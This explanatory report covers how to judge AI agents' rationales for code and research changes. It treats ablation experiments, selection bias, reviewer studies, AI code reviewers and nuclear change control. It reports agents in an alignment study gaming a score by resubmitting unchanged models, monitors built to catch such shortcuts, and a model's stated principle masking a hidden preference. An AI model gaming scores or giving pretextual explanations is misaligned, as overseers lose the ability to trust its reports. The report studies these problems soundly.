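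Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this kind of predictive value. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations, for instance on whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is a share of the greatest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

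If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from untrained models' explanations. They suggest the tasks may account for the difference, since Mayne and colleagues used structured profiles with a yes-or-no answer, while CHIVE looks for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. Everyday programming resembles both tasks in some ways, so it is unclear which result applies to a coding agent's rationales.

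Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Each choice might seem defensible alone, but together they suggest a preference that the stated principle concealed. A lawyer would call the principle a pretext if a person had offered it to hide that preference, but the experiment does not show that GPT-5.2 intended to hide anything.

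Checking the merits of each decision is least informative when several options are defensible. Suppose an agent chooses the same company's database in 40 projects. The product is good, so the agent's reasons are sound every time and 40 reviewers approve. But the agent may favour that company even when a rival is slightly better. The team could test this by swapping the two companies' names in the documentation, leaving the technical details unchanged, and rerunning the agent. If the agent still chose the database with the original company's name, the team would have found a bias that could affect every later project. This is a better use of 90 sessions than testing one cache, although the team would have to repeat the test when it changed the model.

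## Ablation experiments and explanatory stories in machine learning

An AI system that runs machine learning research has to explain both why it chose a change and why the change works. Researchers usually justify a change with a score, such as a lower loss (a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are), and a story about what the change does inside the model to improve the score. Theory seldom predicts which change to a large neural network will help, so researchers try many and keep the ones that improve the score. The story may come afterwards, or it may be the hunch that led to the attempt. Anyone with enough computing power can check the score by training the model again, but the story is a causal claim and needs a separate test.

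Some researchers report an improvement without explaining it. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tested several new versions of one layer of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They improved the scores, and Shazeer offered no explanation, jokingly crediting "divine benevolence". This at least made it clear to readers that the gain was measured but its cause was unknown. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier asked for similar candour in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They accepted hunches but wanted papers to separate explanation from speculation, and they cited the usual account of batch normalisation as a case where the two were confused.

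### Batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. A neural network is made of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those it receives from the layer below. During training, the network processes examples in small batches. Batch normalisation takes a number in a layer, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If three examples give the values 2, 4 and 6, the normalised values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

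Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift". By this they meant that the numbers reaching any one layer keep shifting as the other layers change during training, so the layer has to keep adapting to them. The explanation was plausible, and networks with batch normalisation did train faster and work with a wider range of settings. Within about three years, most new designs used it almost by default.

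Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation separately from the method. They found that the numbers inside a network without batch normalisation were fairly stable too, which left little shift for the method to remove. They then deliberately restored the shifting that batch normalisation was supposed to prevent, by adding random noise after the normalisation step and changing the noise's average and spread throughout training. If the explanation were right, the network should have lost most of the benefit, but it trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation.

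Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes the "optimization landscape" smoother. Each training step follows the slope of the loss at the network's current position. On a smooth landscape, the slope changes gradually, so training can safely take longer steps.

Developers who had adopted batch normalisation because of its scores lost nothing when the first explanation failed. The failure could hurt only people who tried to build on that explanation, for example by designing a better way to keep each layer's inputs stable. A team that records a mechanism with a change should say whether anybody has tested it, because a later developer may rely on the mechanism even if the original team did not.

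### What removing a component measures

An ablation experiment removes one component of a system and measures the effect. Suppose a research agent lowers a language model's loss from 2.50 to 2.42 with two changes. Change A makes the model take larger steps during training, and change B limits the size of any unusually large step. The agent trains the model with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

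| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| **With A** | 2.48 | 2.42 |

Removing A from the finished model raises the loss by 0.08, from 2.42 to 2.50. Removing B raises it by 0.06, to 2.48. These increases add up to 0.14, but the total gain is only 0.08, so a rationale could easily mislead by presenting them as what each change contributed.

The figures don't add up because the changes depend on each other. On its own, A gains 0.02 and B gains nothing. Together they gain 0.08, so most of the improvement appears only when both are present. Statisticians call this extra part the interaction:

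interaction = 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.00 = 0.06

Removing either change also removes the whole interaction, so adding the two ablation effects counts it twice. Subtracting the interaction once from their sum of 0.14 gives the true total of 0.08.

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of changes. With two changes, it needs the same versions of the model as removing one change at a time, plus just one more with neither change. Without that version, a reader who added 0.08 and 0.06 to 2.42 would conclude that the loss was 2.56 before either change.

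The full design also allows the credit to be divided consistently. The effect of A is 0.02 without B and 0.08 with it, an average of 0.05. The effect of B is 0 without A and 0.06 with it, an average of 0.03. The averages add up to the combined effect of 0.08. But knowing that B helps only if A is present is more useful to a maintainer than either average, because a developer who removes A by going back to smaller steps can then delete B as well.

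Testing every combination of ten components takes 1,024 versions, while removing them one at a time takes 11. Researchers can test only the combinations of components they suspect of interacting, but this will miss an interaction that nobody suspected.

### The best of 50 useless changes

If an agent trains the same model twice, it gets slightly different losses, because training starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order. A number called the seed controls this randomness. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds and the agent trains each version three times. The standard error of the difference between two versions, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is then

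0.01 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.008

The drops of 0.08 and 0.06 are about ten and seven times the standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. The gain of 0.02 from A alone is only about two and a half times the standard error, which is weaker evidence, especially from three runs.

This calculation assumes that the agent tested one change and reported what it found. Suppose instead that it tries 50 changes, none of which has any effect, and compares each with a separate set of three control runs. The apparent gains will average zero, but some will be positive by luck. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 50 will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above zero, or about 0.018 (2.25 × 0.008).

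| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.018 |
| 150 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 |

The agent could then write that the winning change "lowered the loss by 0.018, averaged over three seeds", and explain why the change should lower the loss. The measurement would be accurate and match the logs. If all 50 changes share the same three control runs, the best apparent gain averages about 0.013, but one unlucky set of control runs then makes all 50 changes look good at once.

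The remedy is to retrain the winner and the control with new seeds and report only the new difference. The agent picked the winner partly because its first runs were lucky. The new runs are independent of that luck, so the expected gain of a useless change returns to zero. With 12 new runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 0.004, and a real gain of 0.02 would be easy to detect. The confirmation adds 24 runs to the 300 used in the search, an increase of 8%.

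Averaging old runs with new ones would leave some of the luck in the estimate. With three of each, a winning change that has no real effect would still appear to gain about 0.009. The agent should also fix the number of confirmation runs in advance, so that it can't keep adding runs until the result looks good. The rationale should state how many changes the agent tried.

Retraining with new seeds accounts only for the randomness of training. All 50 changes were tested on the same questions, so the winner may just happen to suit those questions. Detecting this requires test data that wasn't used to select the winner.

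### What an ablation leaves open

Even a perfectly measured ablation does not show why a component works. Removing batch normalisation slows training, as both explanations of its benefit predict. Santurkar and colleagues distinguished between the explanations by keeping batch normalisation and interfering with the supposed cause of its benefit. Deleting a sentence from an agent's brief follows the same logic, but it tests what influenced the agent's choice, not why the design works.

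The agent could test its story about change B in a similar way. If it writes that B helps by stopping rare, very large steps from undoing earlier progress, it could apply the same limit to an equal number of randomly chosen steps instead. If the loss were still 2.42, the benefit would not depend on limiting the large steps in particular, and the story would be wrong even though B belongs in the model.

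An ablation is also weak evidence about other models and settings. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues rebuilt many published modifications to the transformer in a shared codebase and compared them on the same tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, though Shazeer's unexplained layers did. A rationale for a change tested on a small model should therefore give the model's size, the data and the length of training, so that a reader can see how much the new use differs from the original test.

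Someone must first think of the right ablation. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested whether AI models can do so. In one task, a model read a machine learning paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations, which judge models compared with the paper's own ablations. In the other, the model read a complete conference submission and proposed two missing ablations, which judge models compared with reviewers' requests. GPT-5.4 did best, finding 45% of the reference ablations averaged over the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched one. Ten doctoral students, each working on one paper, scored about 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.42 for the best model. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

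Few of the failures seem to be valuable proposals that were simply missing from the reference list. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 that Abramovich and Chechik examined, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only seven others were worth running. The models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement. For replacements, they often suggested a different setting of the same component.

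In 41 of a sample of 50 papers, the authors agreed that the ablations reviewers requested were valid and added them in their reply or a later revision. People who know a method well still overlook useful tests of it, or avoid them. A team that requires ablations from an agent should probably let a reviewer choose at least one.

### Agents that test 150 methods

Agents can run far more experiments than people, which makes the selection problem worse. In the 800-hour Anthropic project mentioned earlier, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

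In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made AI agents write a rationale for every method. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

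Before training, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" covering the method's motivation, related work, training objective and data. The system froze this text before anybody saw a result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data. Another compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the work. Any edit to the code required a new approval.

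These rules should catch many inaccurate descriptions, and they stop an agent from inventing a motivation once it knows the score. But the agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, each with a motivation written in advance. The highest-scoring method would appear to confirm its motivation, even if it scored well partly by luck or for some other reason. The monitors checked whether the paper described the code, but not whether the motivation explained the score.

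Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result had been closed, so a model that went from 0.60 to 0.90 scored 75%. For deception, the agents scored 85% and human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. The 28 human researchers were experienced, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They worked on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

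Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards.

Chen and colleagues did take precautions against being misled by luck. The agents never saw one of the benchmarks, and the top-ranked method for each of the ten failures still beat the untrained model on it. The researchers used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, then measured the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Because they had not used Petri to select methods, its results are free of the bias from picking the best score. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Luck may have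 inflated the reported gains, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

The agents discovered the selection problem too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 logged attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. If the system had averaged repeated scores instead of keeping the best one, an agent would have had little to gain from resubmitting.

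Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on their own system, using sycophancy as the test case. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the initial literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive. Even that may be too strong, because the starting scores of the two comparisons differ by about six points, roughly the same as the drop without the forum.

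Methods became more complex and scored higher as a run went on, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that the added parts helped. Agents that extend one another's code can carry a useless component through dozens of versions because none of them has a reason to remove it. Removing each component in turn from the winning method and rerunning it with fresh seeds would show which ones a maintainer can delete.

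### Judging proposals before running them

All of these checks require a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise. An automated programme could then produce compelling work with critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. For fuzzy tasks, reviewers may have to rely mostly on a written argument.

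*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge AI safety research proposals without running the experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model must pick the one the researcher preferred.

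The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. None of the other models scored clearly above the 50% that guessing would give.

The calculation for the 50 useless changes applies here too. If a model guesses on 92 pairs, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the study compared 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. This is only a rough guide, because the models judged the same pairs and each score is an average over several versions of the prompt. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. When it had to score one proposal at a time, its score also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with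 effort in both formats.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier judgments, the models' written justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

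The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies only to a subset chosen for clear preferences, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile.

Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. Every model used the same coding agent, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. *TasteVal* measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The estimate of its advantage is imprecise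 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37 times).

The two tests differ in more than access to results, so they can't show that feedback alone accounts for the gap. They do suggest that a reviewer with limited time should give little weight to a current model's written argument that an experiment is promising, and considerably more to a small trial with its controls and failed attempts on record.

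## What explanations do for reviewers' understanding and judgment

A reviewer who reads a rationale may trust the agent more, agree with it more often, make better decisions, or understand the code better later. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. Suppose an agent recommends merging ten changes, of which eight are good. One reviewer finds the rationales persuasive and approves all ten, agreeing with the agent every time but making only eight correct decisions. A second reviewer rejects only the two bad changes, so agreement falls to 80% but all ten decisions are correct. A month later, neither reviewer may be able to explain why one of the changes set a cache to expire after 60 seconds.

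### Three levels of explanation in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, compared three levels of explanation. Thirty-four people who knew Python each reviewed nine real pull requests, each with fewer than 55 changed lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each pull request. For three of them, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of comments giving reasons. For the last three, they saw the comments and highlights in the code, and could point at a highlight to see a detailed explanation.

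| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Trust was highest with full explanations and agreement with moderate ones. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences in the first two rows remained significant: trust was higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was higher with comments than without them. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance, and the times did not differ significantly. A programming error caused some pull requests to appear more often with one level of explanation than another, so part of any difference may come from the code in the pull requests.

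The second row doesn't distinguish correct decisions from agreement with the AI, because GPT-4o's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the pull request. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading any code would have scored 100%. So the experiment can't show whether explanations help reviewers catch bad advice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a follow-up that includes flawed recommendations.

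The researchers suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to object to. Every response they classified as disagreeing with the AI's reasoning, or being unsure of it, came from the condition with full explanations. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the AI's recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change. A team would want this kind of scrutiny, but here the decision counted as an error because the project had rejected the change.

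Many participants probably didn't read the full explanations. The comments averaged 320 words per pull request, and the detailed explanations added another 473. Reading both at 240 words a minute would take over three minutes, longer than the average review took. Participants may have trusted the system partly because it offered so much detail, whether or not they used it.

These explanations also differ from a design rationale because they defend a reviewer's verdict, not an author's choice. The model wrote the detailed explanations after making its recommendation, so they may include post hoc reasons.

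### Whether explanations help people understand code

There is better evidence that an explanation can help people understand what a line of code does. The tool Ivie puts short notes directly under AI-generated code. For a line that blurs an image, it might label one number as the size of the blur. In *Ivie* (2024), 32 programmers completed two five-minute tasks with an unfamiliar image-processing library, one with the notes and one with a chatbot that could also explain code. They then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the main function call in each task, getting 90.2% right after using the notes and 65.0% after using the chatbot.

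Guessing would score about 50%, so the chatbot group's result is quite weak. However, the study compared two ways of explaining code and had no group without explanations. The chatbot's answers usually contained the same facts, but in much longer text and in a separate window. The result therefore supports placing short explanations beside the code they describe. It is weaker evidence for giving the reasons behind a design, because a note under the cache's 60 would explain that the number is a lifetime in seconds, not why the agent chose it.

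A clear explanation can also be wrong. In a check of 100 of *Ivie*'s notes, 97 were correct, but the notes covered only two function calls. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covered 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI explanations of code were often inaccurate or unclear. Newer models probably do better.

Most of the other studies compare people who had AI help with people who had less or none. They show how much understanding people lose when an AI writes the code, and a rationale would have to make up for that loss.

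In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot. For a third method, participants read only the task description. The researchers then planted errors, such as a reversed condition, in each participant's two solutions and in a prepared solution to the third task. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote alone, 80.0% in the code they wrote with the chatbot, and 66.9% in the prepared solution, which they had not seen before.

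The last figure is the most relevant to a reviewer, who usually sees an agent's code for the first time in the pull request. These reviewers had a clear description of a small task and still missed a third of the errors. Participants also took about twice as long per error in unseen code as in code they had written with the chatbot. Oertel and colleagues didn't give anyone a rationale, so the experiment can't show how many more errors participants would have found with one.

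In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when an AI helps them use an unfamiliar tool. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored about 65%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which are probably the closest to what a reviewer does.

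Within the AI group, scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Anthropic, where the study took place, reports that people who had the AI generate code and then worked on understanding it averaged 86%. People who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, about the same as the group without AI. Those who left the coding to the AI scored below 40%. This suggests that asking questions helps more than receiving an explanation along with the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The AI group was also divided into six patterns of use, so each average covers only a handful of people.

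Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 15 graduate students who added features to an unfamiliar web application. With GitHub Copilot, the students finished the first task in about half the time and passed more tests. They scored 48% on questions about the code with Copilot and 52% without, not a significant difference. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so their scores did not improve even though they knew the application better when they used Copilot.

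The students who understood the code best switched from writing code to rereading it about 11 times per session, compared with about twice for the others. Lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while higher-scoring students spent 8%. Reading the responses may not have caused the poor understanding, since students who were already lost had more reason to consult Copilot. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more AI text improves understanding.

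*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday work with agents. In it, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files, and others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent group produced more accurate websites but scored much lower on questions about their own code. They could review each diff and read a summary of what the agent had done, but this evidently didn't make up for not writing the code. The experiment can't show whether the summaries helped at all, because no group used the agent without them. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

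| Study | People | Comparison | Did it test explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 34 | Three levels of explanation for an AI's verdict | Yes, but never with wrong advice |
| *Ivie* | 32 | Notes beside the code or a chatbot | Yes, two formats |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Own code, AI-assisted code and unseen code | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Learning with or without AI | No, though some participants asked for them |
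| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Working with or without Copilot | No |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | An agent or a chatbot | No, though the agent supplied summaries |

None of the six tested whether a reviewer who reads an agent's reasons for a change makes a better decision about merging it.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Research on other kinds of decisions offers a theory of when explanations should help. By 2023, researchers had run many experiments in which an AI gave advice, sometimes with an explanation, and a person made the final decision. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and judging whether a hotel or product review was fake. Explanations often made people trust the AI more, in one experiment regardless of the explanations' quality. In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, which researchers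 call over-reliance.

Over-reliance can be mistaken for success when it raises accuracy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own and the AI is right 90% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to accept everything the AI recommends, their accuracy rises to 90%, although they have stopped judging for themselves. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy to 60%.

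For this reason, Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use a stricter standard, complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They argue that an explanation can achieve this only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and the person has to decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is usually wrong. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can recognise every correct answer from the AI and solves the remaining problems alone, the team's accuracy is

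0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The team does slightly better than either the person or the AI alone. The formula leaves out the time spent checking, and an improvement of two percentage points might not be worth that time.

Many explanations fail this test. For example, an AI might say that a film review is positive and highlight a sentence praising the special effects. The highlight is real and relevant, but the writer may go on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find out, and one who is impressed by the highlight may not bother. The explanation "A cache reduces the load on the database" for the shop's change has the same problem. It is true, but the reviewer can't tell from it whether this cache is a good idea.

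Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 results showed this benefit, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce it without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld proposed the theory it supports and classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before the experiment.

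They suggest one such test, in which a person must decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. Drawing the shortest path to only the recommended exit should help very little, because the person still can't compare it with the others, while drawing the shortest path to each exit should help a lot. They had not run this experiment, but it closely resembles the choice between a cache and an index. A load test that measures 60 milliseconds with the cache shows that the cache works, but a reviewer judging whether it was the best option also needs the index's 140 milliseconds and a way to rerun both tests.

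Fok and Weld's theory does not require an explanation to be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. If an agent draws a valid path through the maze, how it found the path doesn't matter when deciding whether to accept it. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at. Faithfulness may therefore matter when deciding whether to let an agent merge its own changes, even if it doesn't when approving one cache.

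A bad explanation can also lead a reviewer to reject a good change. If the shop's agent defends a suitable cache with an irrelevant benchmark, reviewers may reject the cache or have to work out for themselves why it is suitable, and in both cases the explanation saves no time.

When reviewers see the explanation may also matter. Several of the earlier experiments found that an explanation shown before people had formed their own view tended to anchor them to the AI's answer. A reviewer could therefore read the request and the diff first, note any doubts, and only then open the rationale. This would take longer, but it would fit what practitioners say they need. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that independent reasoning matters more to them than tests or explanations before they approve AI-written work. Fok and Weld discuss another possibility, in which the AI presents evidence for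 and against several options without recommending one, so that the person has to choose.

### AI reviewers that name a defect and pass the patch

An AI reviewer's explanation can be more useful than its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong. Of these, 52 failed a stricter set of tests, and the other three mishandled an input that neither set covered.

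The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and effort level. More effort helped. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. In every setting, the models rejected at most 20% of the correct patches.

Shen and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, compare the text of each review with the known defect. The table covers all 495 reviews of wrong patches.

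| What the review said about the known defect | Patch rejected | Patch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Named it | 146 | 111 |
| Named part of it | 23 | 64 |
| Did not name it | 36 | 115 |

In 111 of the 290 acceptances, the model's comments described the defect, but its verdict was still to accept the patch. An automatic system using only the verdict would have merged all 111 patches, while a person who read the comments might have stopped them.

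The models may have had good grounds for passing some of these patches. They were told to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six patches where the report clearly did require it. An AI classified the requirements, and six patches are too few for a reliable rate, but the headline figures probably understate how well the models review.

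The shop could face the same ambiguity. An AI reviewer might correctly notice that four web servers can show four different prices for the same product, then approve the cache because the request doesn't include a consistency requirement. The shop should decide whether the price differences matter, but a manager who sees only a green tick would not know about them.

A team could instead hold back any patch whose review names a functional defect. This rule would reverse the 111 acceptances that named the known defect, raising the share of wrong patches stopped from 41% to 64%, averaged over the nine settings. It would also hold back some correct patches, but the number is unknown because Shen and colleagues did not examine the comments on correct patches that the models accepted. A team could test the rule on its own past changes before adopting it.

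The models in this experiment were given the bug report and the code but no explanation from the agent that wrote the patch. Shen and colleagues plan to add a note from the patch's author in a later study. Such a note might help an AI reviewer find the right test, or it might lead the reviewer to drop a valid objection. That risk seems real, since the AI judges that Advani tested tended to accept agents' confident claims of success.

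## Written justification of changes in nuclear power and medical devices

For decades, some regulated industries have required written reasons for changes. Their procedures, known as change control, require someone to assess a change, document the assessment and approve it before the change takes effect. The US nuclear industry is a useful example because one of its failures led to several public investigations.

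### Eight questions about a reactor

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner's application includes a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations that show how it would withstand various accidents. Over the following decades the owner will want to replace pumps, rewrite procedures and change repair methods. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962, determines which of these changes need the NRC's approval first. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

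The owner's staff first screen each change, a step that comes from industry guidance rather than from the regulation. They decide whether the change could adversely affect anything important that the safety report describes. If not, they record why and go ahead. Otherwise, they evaluate the change against eight criteria. A change needs a licence amendment, which NRC must approve in advance, if it meets any of these criteria or alters the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence.

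Most changes are never evaluated against the eight criteria. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) describes an owner that wanted to install a flood outlet device. The owner's staff screened the change because the device would affect equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. They concluded that it needed no further evaluation, and NRC inspectors who later read the screening agreed.

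Suppose an owner wants to replace a backup cooling pump that starts in 10 seconds with one that takes 12. The engineers rerun an accident calculation to check that the water would still arrive in time. Under the guidance, a change counts as adverse if somebody has to redo an analysis to show it is acceptable, so this change needs a full evaluation. The answers below are invented.

| Would the change... | The new pump |
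|---|---|
| make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | No. The pump starts only after an accident has begun. |
| make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | No. The new model failed no more often than the old one in 500 test starts. |
| make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse? | No. The new calculation shows no additional release of radiation. |
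| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | No. A second pump takes over, as before. |
| make a new type of accident possible? | No. The pump has the same position and carries the same water. |
| make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible? | No. It can fail to start or stop early, like the old one. |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No. The fuel's metal casing gets slightly hotter but stays below its limit. |
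| depart from a method of evaluation in the safety report? | No. The engineers used the same computer program. |

The owner can install this pump without asking NRC. It must keep a written evaluation that gives the basis for its conclusion, so answering "no" to all eight questions without explanation would not be enough. It must also keep its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send NRC a summary at least every two years.

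The last question is unusual because it concerns the owner's calculations instead of the plant. An owner may adjust part of an existing calculation method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. But it may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application. Without these limits, an owner could make a doubtful change look safe by choosing a method that gives more favorable results.

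Few screened changes lead to a full evaluation, and even fewer to a licence amendment. The inspector general's audit reports about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year. These criteria alone lead to about one licence amendment per site every ten years, during which a site with two reactors would carry out about 9,500 screenings.

### New steam generators at San Onofre

San Onofre was a nuclear plant on the Californian coast with two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. Each had two steam generators, which are heat exchangers the height of a six-storey building. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water outside them, and the steam drives a turbine. The tubes also keep the radioactive water from escaping. By the early 2000s the original generators were wearing out, and the owner, Southern California Edison, ordered four new ones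 from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would install the replacement steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59. This was normal, as 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under this rule since 1989, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). But Edison's new generators differed from the old ones. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, different tube supports and about 24 tons of extra weight.

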